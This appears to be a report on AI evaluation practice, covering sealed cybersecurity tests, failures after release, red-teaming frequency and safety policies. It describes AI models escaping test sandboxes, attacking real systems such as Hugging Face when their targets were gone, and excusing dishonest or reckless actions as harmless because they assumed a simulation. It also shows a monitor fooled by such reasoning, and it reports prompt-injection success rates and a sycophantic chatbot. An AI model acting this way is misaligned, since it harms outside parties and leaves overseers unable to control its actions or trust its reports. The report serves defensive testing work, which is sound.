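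An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents support that claim, but they don't rebut the allegation about undisclosed incidents. The court had not ruled by early December.

### Keeping the next test sealed

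After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the sandbox should connect to nothing except the model, and testers should check this before every evaluation. Before the July review, Anthropic had largely relied on the sandbox being configured correctly. Its partners should now also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and preferably inside a second sandbox. A configuration check alone wouldn't have caught OpenAI's problem, because the flaw was in the software. An escape test might have, but over thousands of later runs a model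 may find a flaw that it missed in a short test, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable. A model that can't reach its target may look for another one, as the early Opus 4.6 and the internal research model did. OpenAI unintentionally gave many of the agents in its test impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't always easy to tell whether such a task has a solution. A task can also become impossible halfway through, so models need a way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

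Testers should state limits in the prompt as instructions. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, and if the description is false, the model has reason to think any website it reaches is fake. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. The refund shop could make the same mistake by telling its assistant all payments in the test are imaginary. If an engineer had accidentally connected the real payment account, the assistant would have no reason to hold back. An instruction to refund only the orders on a given list would still protect the shop's money.

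Good evidence suggests that explicit instructions help. An explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's experiment, and more explicit instructions nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's later simulation. But an instruction may lose its effect during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three more turns separated the reminder from the action. Those reminders came after the model had already begun a harmful course of action, so a clear limit at the beginning might work better.

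Finally, testers should watch runs live. Anthropic now uses an automated classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. It reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour from the incidents, but it built them after those incidents, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

An existing monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would therefore make sense.

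### What does sealing cost in realism?

A sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal, who would have internet access. That was a sensible reason for AISI to leave internet access on, although it no longer does so as standard. Testers can reduce the problem by putting copies of useful software and documents inside the sandbox. This is probably enough for many tests of hacking skill, since a model can show that it can break into a machine without attacking a real victim.

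It is much harder to find out whether a model would stop on reaching a real system, because a sealed sandbox doesn't contain one. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The accidental connection revealed it, but nobody could responsibly repeat that experiment on strangers. In the simulated version, the models may have behaved badly only because they had correctly recognised a simulation.

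Using more simulations could make the problem worse. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suspects that this makes its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on fake websites by saying that the sites were fake. It was right, but the habit is dangerous because the model can't reliably tell fake websites from real ones.

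Cutting off the web also postpones some of the risk. A model that people will use to fill in forms online will eventually encounter real websites, if not in testing, then in internal use or with customers. By then it will usually have its safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the hacking. But safeguards against hacking may not stop a model from submitting a false form.

A complete ban on internet access makes more sense as a temporary measure than a permanent one. Anthropic allows for exceptions where testers can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Testers could also set up their own websites on the public internet and let the model reach only those. The sites would have genuine addresses and security certificates, but no strangers' data. The model could still guess that it was being tested, and testers would still have to make sure the connection led nowhere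 else.

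## What can testing after release find, and what does it miss?

The refund assistant may pass all 402 of the shop's test messages in March and still fail real customers in June. Testing after release is meant to catch such failures. It is fairly good at finding the ones users complain about, though this often takes weeks, and poor at finding harm that nobody reports.

### How a system that passed can fail later

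Any part of the system can change. The AI company may replace the model with a newer version that applies the refund rules differently. A manager at the shop may add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies, and the assistant may then stop explaining why it has turned a customer down. If an engineer adds a function for cancelling orders, the assistant may cancel an order that the customer only wanted to ask about. A server fault can make the assistant's answers worse even if the model hasn't changed.

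People also start using the system differently, and can then get worse results from an unchanged model. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that users were connecting the agent to more outside tools than before, and that more of their sessions involved "compaction". When a conversation nearly fills the space the model can read at once, Codex has the model summarise it, then replaces the conversation with the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that the agent did worse the more often a session was compacted.

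Attackers also learn, and new attacks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In the best-documented case of a released model getting worse, the model itself had not changed. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three separate faults in these systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

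The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally raised the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next one probably would too. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

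The second fault, a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips, began on 25 August. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random from the likely candidates. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious error.

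The third fault also affected the choice of the next token, but it was much harder to find. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software compares probabilities held on several chips to find the highest. Some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 30.04% and 30.01% would be equal in 16-bit but not in 32-bit, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. As a result, the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024.

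On 26 August engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of model and workload. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

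Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and by releasing them to a small group first. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing error would also have been hard to see in an average success rate because it affected a minority of requests. If a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average falls by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by only 1.6 points when 16% are. A benchmark run on a separate test server, outside the live routing, would show no fall.

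Users exposed the problem. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. An invented example shows why. The shop has 100,000 refund chats a month and normally gets 300 complaints, give or take 17 by chance. If a fault affects 0.8% of chats and one affected customer in 50 complains, the shop gets 16 extra complaints, which could easily be chance. If the fault affects 16% of chats, it gets 320 extra, far too many to be chance.

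A count of complaints doesn't identify the cause. Reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change because the change had seemed ordinary. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random decline. Anthropic added the older model Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September, 17 days after the faulty code went live.

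Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Testing the live service matters more for the routing error, because only a test routed the same way as a customer's message can end up on the wrong server.

### Later cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Another wave of complaints came the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model. The table shows how long all six problems lasted.

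| What changed | Dates | Days until the fix | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person |
| A wrong setting favoured unlikely tokens | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code |
| New code exposed a bug in choosing tokens | 26 August – 4 September 2025 (12 September for Opus 3) | 9–17 | Quality that varied from one try to the next |
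| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | Faster but less intelligent work |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| The system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 – 20 April 2026 | 4 | Worse code |

Anthropic changed the default deliberately. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much quicker, and the company chose speed, but users disagreed with that choice. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the company had misjudged what users wanted.

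The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was a more ordinary failure of testing. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had started. The code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

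The new prompt set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. This was the quickest of the six fixes, mainly because the engineers were already looking for a problem.

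Meanwhile, a user, Stella Laurenzo, had audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms she reported are consistent with it.

OpenAI investigated Codex because of public complaints, although neither staff use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. The company moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. Tibo reports that the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team found no single large fault, but it did find that some older hardware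 performed slightly worse and that a bug made the model change language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The complaints therefore had some basis, although users were probably wrong to suspect a general decline.

### What each method finds

Developers have six main ways of looking for failures after release. The delays below are rough guesses because they depend mostly on how often somebody looks.

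| Method | What it finds best | How late | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning fixed tests | Tasks that used to work and no longer do | Hours, if the tests run continuously on the live service | Anything nobody has written a test for |
| Reading a sample of real traffic | Common failures, including new kinds, and their prevalence | Days | Rare failures, and conversations closed to review |
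| User reports | Failures that annoy people | Days to weeks | Mistakes that users don't notice or rather like |
| Rewards for reported flaws | Attacks that a skilled outsider can demonstrate | Whenever somebody finds one | Faults that the scheme doesn't pay for |
| Outside audits | Problems the company didn't look for or didn't publish | Weeks to months | Internal causes; the audit may also test a different setup |
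| Fresh red teaming | New ways to attack the current system | The time until the next exercise | How often a failure occurs in ordinary use |

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, but a small test can easily miss a small decline. Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. With 400 tasks, chance alone typically moves the difference between two runs by about 3 points, as much as the decline itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 3,700 tasks for each version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this number, because some of the chance variation cancels out.

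The shop can also read 200 real chats a week, chosen at random. If the assistant makes a certain mistake in 0.8% of chats, the sample has an 80% chance of containing at least one example. The reader still has to recognise it. A Thai word in an English sentence is obvious, but a polite refusal looks correct unless somebody checks the order date. Anthropic's routing error would have been even harder to recognise, since a single mediocre answer could be normal variation in the model's output.

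User reports can reveal failures that nobody defined in advance. They work best for odd symptoms, because if a shop normally gets no complaints about Thai text, a single one is enough to suggest a problem. They work badly for flattery, as OpenAI discovered when users gave the sycophantic GPT-4o a thumbs-up. Customers are also unlikely to report errors in their favour, such as receiving £40 too much.

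A reward scheme pays outsiders to report flaws, usually with a demonstration. It attracts people who enjoy breaking things and who might otherwise publish or exploit what they find. But they will look for whatever earns a reward. If the shop pays for tricks that extract money, it will get reports of fake receipts but not of the misspelled product names that cause the assistant to reject valid claims.

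Red teaming after release has an advantage over red teaming before launch because testers can attack the finished system with its real tools and safeguards, and can try methods that attackers have invented since. But one exercise is hard to compare with the next. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results depend on who takes part, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and whether the model has tools. If the shop's second red team finds fewer flaws than the first, the assistant may have improved, or the second team may have been less inventive. Having the second team repeat the first team's attacks before trying its own would help to distinguish these explanations.

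### Voting questions and the wrong front door

Outside auditors can ask questions that a company would rather not ask, but they don't always test what the public uses. For example, a nonprofit checking a chatbot's answers about how to vote might send half its questions through the API, which is easier to automate than the website.

The website may add a system prompt, a web search or a notice that sends people to an official source. Without those additions, a model reached through the API may give last year's registration deadline from its training data. If 30% of the API's answers and 10% of the website's are wrong, and the nonprofit combines equal numbers of each, it will report an error rate of 20%, which is too low for the API and too high for the website.

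The nonprofit should ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publish the results for each separately. The API results would be useful on their own, because a local newspaper that builds a voting assistant on the model would use the API and might not add any safeguards.

A test of one interface can make another look better than it is, as well as worse. The Claude Code problems of 2026 affected several of Anthropic's own products but not the API, so an auditor who tested Claude only through the API would have missed the problems customers were complaining about.

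Published audits of chatbots' answers about voting have produced quite different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time. PBS reported on a much older test of five models, from early 2024, in which participants rated more than half the answers inaccurate.

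The figures of more than half of answers in 2024 and nearly a third in 2026 don't show that errors fell, because they count different things. A correct answer can still be incomplete, and a correct and complete answer may not mention the state's election office. The studies also used different questions and chatbots, and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) looked at gaps between languages, which a test in English alone can't find. Measuring improvement requires putting the same questions to the same products again and grading the answers by the same rules, while updating the correct answers when election law changes.

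### What nobody sees

Protecting users' privacy is worthwhile, but it can cause an AI company to miss failures. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. It acknowledges that this slowed its search for the serving faults, because engineers couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A business contract may go further and forbid the AI company to keep or read the customer's data. The refund shop would have good reason to ask for this, since its chats contain names and addresses. But then the AI company can't discover that its new model mishandles refunds unless the shop tells it.

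Developers can reduce the problem by having software count errors without showing anyone the text, or by asking users to submit a single conversation. People who agree to submit conversations are not a random sample, so a developer who relies on them will learn mostly about what annoys its keenest users.

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no traffic to review. Bengio and colleagues note that people can use such models outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace. The developer can keep testing the original weights, but it won't know how other people have modified them. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the flawed one.

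Even complete access to conversations wouldn't reveal all the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. She thanks it, so she looks satisfied in the transcript, then misses the real deadline and never mentions it again. A reviewer could find the mistake by checking the date, but couldn't tell whether she would otherwise have voted. Some effects, such as a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement, may not involve a wrong answer.

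Researchers have to study people to measure such effects. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a UK study of how using AI for political information affected people's knowledge of important issues. Grading the AI's answers can't measure this effect, since a user may ignore a wrong answer, check it elsewhere or misunderstand a correct one.

After a full release, there is often no comparison group. If complaints to the shop rise in January, the new assistant may be worse, or people may be returning Christmas presents. In an A/B test, customers using the old assistant would have been returning presents too, so the shop could have compared the two groups. It could still get a fair comparison by keeping 2% of customers on the old assistant for a few months, but it would have to maintain two systems and knowingly give one group the version it believes is worse.

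OpenAI's engineers found a partial substitute in the Codex investigation. They used statistical models to look for links between how many users kept coming back each hour and details such as the hardware, software version, operating system and time of day. The results pointed to the older hardware as a possible problem, and it also did slightly worse in direct tests of each hardware type. Users presumably hadn't chosen which servers answered them, so this was a better comparison than one between people on cheap and expensive plans. The comparison still wouldn't have revealed a fault that affected every server equally.

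Most of these methods also find a failure only after someone has suffered from it. If a fault affected 0.8% of the shop's chats (the initial rate for Anthropic's routing error) for 30 days, about 800 customers would get a worse answer before the shop fixed it. Fixes also take time to roll out. Anthropic had a fix for the routing error on 4 September but didn't finish rolling it out to its own platforms and Google's cloud until 16 September, and it was still working on Amazon's the next day. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

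### Can tests of the model show how it behaves in use?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that testing a model alone can't establish whether a deployed system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its users need, safely and under proper oversight. They write the system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it (including the prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context (the users, the task and whoever supervises the work). Measuring only M isn't enough to work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

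One example is two medical systems built on the same model. A doctor asks each about an interaction between two drugs. The first system passes the question to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both systems the same score, although the second is clearly safer.

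This logic is hard to dispute, but tests of the model are still useful. They can show that a model knows nothing about drug interactions, which would make it a poor choice for either system. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but they object to treating a good score as evidence about a product that nobody has tested.

They also examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by giving a source or admitting uncertainty. Using real conversations doesn't automatically solve this. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots, but it grades single replies, so it can't show whether a user could correct a misunderstanding three messages later.

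To see how much the surrounding software matters, the researchers ran three models with four different sets of instructions and collected 15 transcripts for each combination, 180 in all. Two people scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which instructions had produced it. Instructions written to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with each of the four sets, and Llama-4-Scout did best as a plain chatbot.

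The samples are small and no real users took part, so the experiment only partly resembles a test of deployed systems. But the differences it found are large enough to matter to the shop. If a line in the system prompt makes today's assistant quote the refund rule it is applying, the shop can't assume the same line will work with the next model.

Companies already measure their deployed systems through A/B tests and records of what users do. But Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, speed, repeat visits and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers or have to do all the work of correcting its mistakes. The shop's records might show that the assistant closes 90% of refund chats without an employee, but not how many customers gave up on a valid claim because the assistant sounded sure of itself.

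The reply works well against the GPT-4o trial, which counted thumbs-up ratings. It is less convincing against companies that also search real traffic for misbehaviour. OpenAI's graders looked for 20 kinds in ChatGPT conversations, including lying about tools and encouraging emotional reliance, neither of which is a commercial measure. But each company chooses its own categories and keeps most of the evidence private, so outsiders can't compare products. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the best version of the objection, which they say is a call to standardise what companies already do. They want developers to publish, with any claim about alignment, which prompts, tools and kinds of user the evidence covers.

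Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view from a much wider survey of research. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In one medical study they cite, models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

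The researchers behind the second result found the errors by testing the models, so a developer who thought of the right test could have found them before release. The result therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion Bengio and colleagues draw from it, that some harms surface only during deployment. The medical study is better evidence of a gap in testing before release, because real patients and doctors ask questions that no test writer would have thought to include.

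## How often should a released model be red-teamed again?

A sensible rule is to run cheap automated attacks after every change and hold a full exercise with human testers every few months, or sooner if something important changes. The best interval between full exercises depends on how often serious weaknesses appear, how much harm each one does before anybody finds it, and how many a round of testing catches.

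One round of red-teaming isn't enough because it tests only one version of the system, with one team, at one time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The results may change with the model, its safeguards or the people attacking it, so an organisation that wants to track those changes has to red-team the model regularly.

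### Calendar, trigger or continuous?

On a calendar schedule, testers hold rounds on fixed dates. Nobody has to notice a change first, so a round can catch an attack that criminals have invented since the last one, even if the system has stayed the same. Outsiders can also easily check whether the company kept to its dates. But if the AI company replaces the refund shop's model a week after the June round, then until the September round customers will use a version that no red team has attacked.

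Deadlines can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted finishing one set three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing (Anthropic, 2026). Doubling the interval seems a large response to a three-day delay, though rushed tests may well miss things that slower ones would find.

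On a trigger schedule, a particular event starts each round of red-teaming, such as a new model version, tool, data source or permission, or news of an attack on a similar system. This concentrates testing where new weaknesses are most likely, whereas a calendar schedule would coincide with these events only by luck. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and red-team its research environments.

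Triggers don't help with changes that nobody notices, and somebody has to decide which changes count. If the shop edits its system prompt three times a week, it can't run a full round each time, and the people who want to release an edit will tend to call it minor. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies looked minor too, but it made Claude Code write worse code. The shop should write its triggers in advance and word them to leave little to argue about, such as "any new function that moves money or changes an order".

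In continuous testing, software attacks the system every night or after every change. It can repeat old attacks exactly or have another model invent variations. This can reveal within hours that an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI is investing in similar automation that uses its models to continuously test the security of its own research environments. But an automated attacker tries only the methods that people have given it or that its model happens to produce.

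Most organisations will therefore need occasional deep exercises as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, uses automated tests of dangerous capabilities for every new model within its scope. It adds "deep dives", which may include red teaming by human experts, for further evidence on whether the automated results are right. A deep exercise would also give the shop new attacks to add to the nightly run.

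### What companies promise and what laws require

Most written commitments concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and wouldn't cover an assistant that wrongly refuses refunds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 companies with such policies addressed how often to evaluate their models, while Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. But a policy can address frequency without naming an interval, and when a policy's main text does name one, it usually applies to a document rather than to model testing.

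| Text | Interval | What else starts work | Duty to test or report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Periodic" deep dives, with no length given | A new frontier model, a significant change in features or access, or an unexpectedly large gain in ability | Test |
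| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | None for capability assessments | First external release, or a later version with important new capabilities | Test |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Decision every 6 months on updating the model's report; review of the framework every 12 | A serious incident, or another reason to doubt that the risk is still acceptable | Mainly report, with a new risk assessment if that doubt arises |
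| California's SB 53 | Review of the developer's framework every year | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Report, and follow the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours to report a safety incident | The incident itself | Report |
| Microsoft's guidance for customers | Every 3 months for high-risk agents, every 6 for others | A model upgrade, a new tool or another significant change | Test, but only as advice |

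Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to describe the company's evaluations and discuss how well its safeguards work, but it doesn't require new tests for each report. It lists red teaming and rewards for reported flaws among the ways to keep assessing attacks on safeguards, but doesn't say how often to use either. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

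Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that its August 2026 Risk Report raised the estimated risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents came to light through accidents and a search of old transcripts. The regular reporting schedule determined when the estimate changed, but it had nothing to do with finding the problem.

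Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To decide whether one is needed, Google runs a smaller check after each round of further training, including general benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to track dangerous capabilities, the framework's main concern. But it would not detect an update that made the model easier to talk out of a refusal without making it more capable, so that would need a separate test.

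The EU's Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

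The exception for unchanged capabilities is poorly suited to red teaming, because a new attack can defeat a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI partly covers this with a separate promise to reassess the risk when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting that risk no longer holds. But OpenAI has to learn about the attack first, and repeat rounds of red teaming are meant to find such attacks.

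California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so its effect on testing depends heavily on what each developer has written. A company that promises quarterly red teaming has to do it, but one that promises only "appropriate" testing has much more freedom, which gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under this law, so the more detailed triggers in its *Preparedness Framework* remain mostly a voluntary commitment. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also sets a deadline for reporting incidents, but that deadline doesn't by itself require developers to look for new ones.

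These policies change often. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026, and in August OpenAI announced it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023.

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* is the only text in the table that names an interval for red teaming itself. It recommends basing the interval on how risky an agent is and how often it changes, and suggests three and six months as reasonable starting points. Each round should repeat the original attacks and add any that researchers have developed since. Staff should then compare the results with earlier ones to see whether an agent now fails an attack it used to resist. Microsoft gives no evidence for choosing three months over two or four, and it sells software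 that schedules these scans. Its intervals are also for automated scans, so they don't settle how often people should run attacks themselves.

### Working out an interval

A simple mathematical model, with invented numbers, shows what the choice of how often to repeat red-teaming depends on. Suppose a company runs a round of red-teaming every T days, and each round costs C. Serious weaknesses arise at random, at an average rate of λ a day. Each one causes an amount of harm h each day until a round finds it and the company fixes it. Every round has the same probability d of finding any particular weakness.

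A new weakness exists for an average of T/2 days before the next round. If that round misses it, it lasts another T days. On average it takes 1/d rounds to find a weakness, so there are 1/d − 1 further waits of T days each. The average time until discovery is therefore:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The total cost per day, including both testing and harm, is:

C/T + λhT(1/d − 1/2)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

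T = √(C / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a round of red-teaming costs $50,000, a serious weakness arises every 60 days on average, and each weakness does $2,000 of harm a day until it is found. If every round finds every weakness, the best interval between rounds is about 55 days. If a round has only a 50% chance of finding each weakness, the best interval falls to about 32 days, because a missed weakness keeps doing harm until a later round finds it.

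| Days between rounds | Daily cost if a round finds everything (d = 1) | Daily cost if it finds half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $3,800 | $4,300 |
| 32 | $2,100 | $3,200 |
| 55 | $1,800 | $3,700 |
| 91 | $2,100 | $5,100 |
| 182 | $3,300 | $9,400 |

The interval between tests doesn't need to be exact. If each round finds every weakness, testing every 32 or 91 days costs only about 15% more than testing every 55 days. But an interval that is far off costs much more, especially when rounds miss weaknesses. If a round finds only half the weaknesses, testing every six months costs about three times as much as testing every 32 days.

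In this model, weaknesses arrive steadily, but in practice many will arrive in bursts after updates. If the same six weaknesses a year all came with four updates, and each round of testing found everything, the company could run a round right after each update, spend $200,000 a year and suffer almost no harm. Testing every 55 days instead would cost about $670,000 a year, counting both rounds and harm.

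Testing only after updates works much less well when each round finds only half the weaknesses, because the ones it misses remain for three months, until the next update. The yearly cost is then about $1.3 million, compared with $1.15 million for a round every 32 days. Adding a second round a week after each update would reduce the cost of testing after updates to about $800,000, provided that the second round finds half of the weaknesses the first one missed.

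The company also rarely knows how much harm an undiscovered weakness does. With perfect rounds, the best interval is 173 days if the harm is $200 a day and 17 days if it is $20,000. A daily average hardly makes sense for the worst failures. A flaw that exposes customers' addresses might do no harm for two months and then enormous harm in an afternoon. It may be better to ask how long the company could defend leaving the system untested.

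The least realistic assumption is probably that every round has a fresh chance of finding each weakness. Suppose instead that every round finds the same half of the weaknesses and misses the other half. A manager who knows only that rounds find half would use d = 0.5 and test every 32 days. But repeating the same round would never find the other half, so the best interval depends only on the weaknesses that the rounds can find, and is about 77 days.

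About three hidden weaknesses accumulate each year, and each does $2,000 of harm a day. If every red-teaming round misses the same kinds of weakness, the company should run rounds less often and spend the savings on a different kind of test.

### Do repeat rounds find new failures?

The evidence on how often to repeat red teaming is mostly indirect. CSET complains that outsiders can see little of companies' red teaming, and readers can't tell from a count of successful attacks how many the previous team had already found.

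An experiment by Anthropic suggests that old attacks can quickly become uninformative. The security company Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. It specialised in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working. Anthropic ran it 200 times in each of 54 scenarios. According to the Anthropic hub, 58% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on coding tasks, and 19% on tasks where the model operates a computer. Against Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded on either kind of task.

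A company that only repeated these attacks might wrongly conclude that it had almost solved the problem. Attackers did better on a different test, a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. They succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases overall, and in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. By comparison, an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would succeed within 15 attempts only about 1.5% of the time. The two tests used different scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a result can depend on which attacks the testers choose.

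The old attacks were still worth running, because if Haiku 5.5 had failed them as often as Haiku 4.5 did, Anthropic would have known its defences hadn't improved. Repeating them after a later update could show whether the improvement had been lost.

Repeating an attack can also find something new when the model's answers vary. The small Llama model that Angell and colleagues studied rarely gave a harmful answer when asked once, but it gave one to most requests at least once in 10,000 tries. These new failures were all on the same list of requests, though, so testers have to change the requests to find weaknesses outside it.

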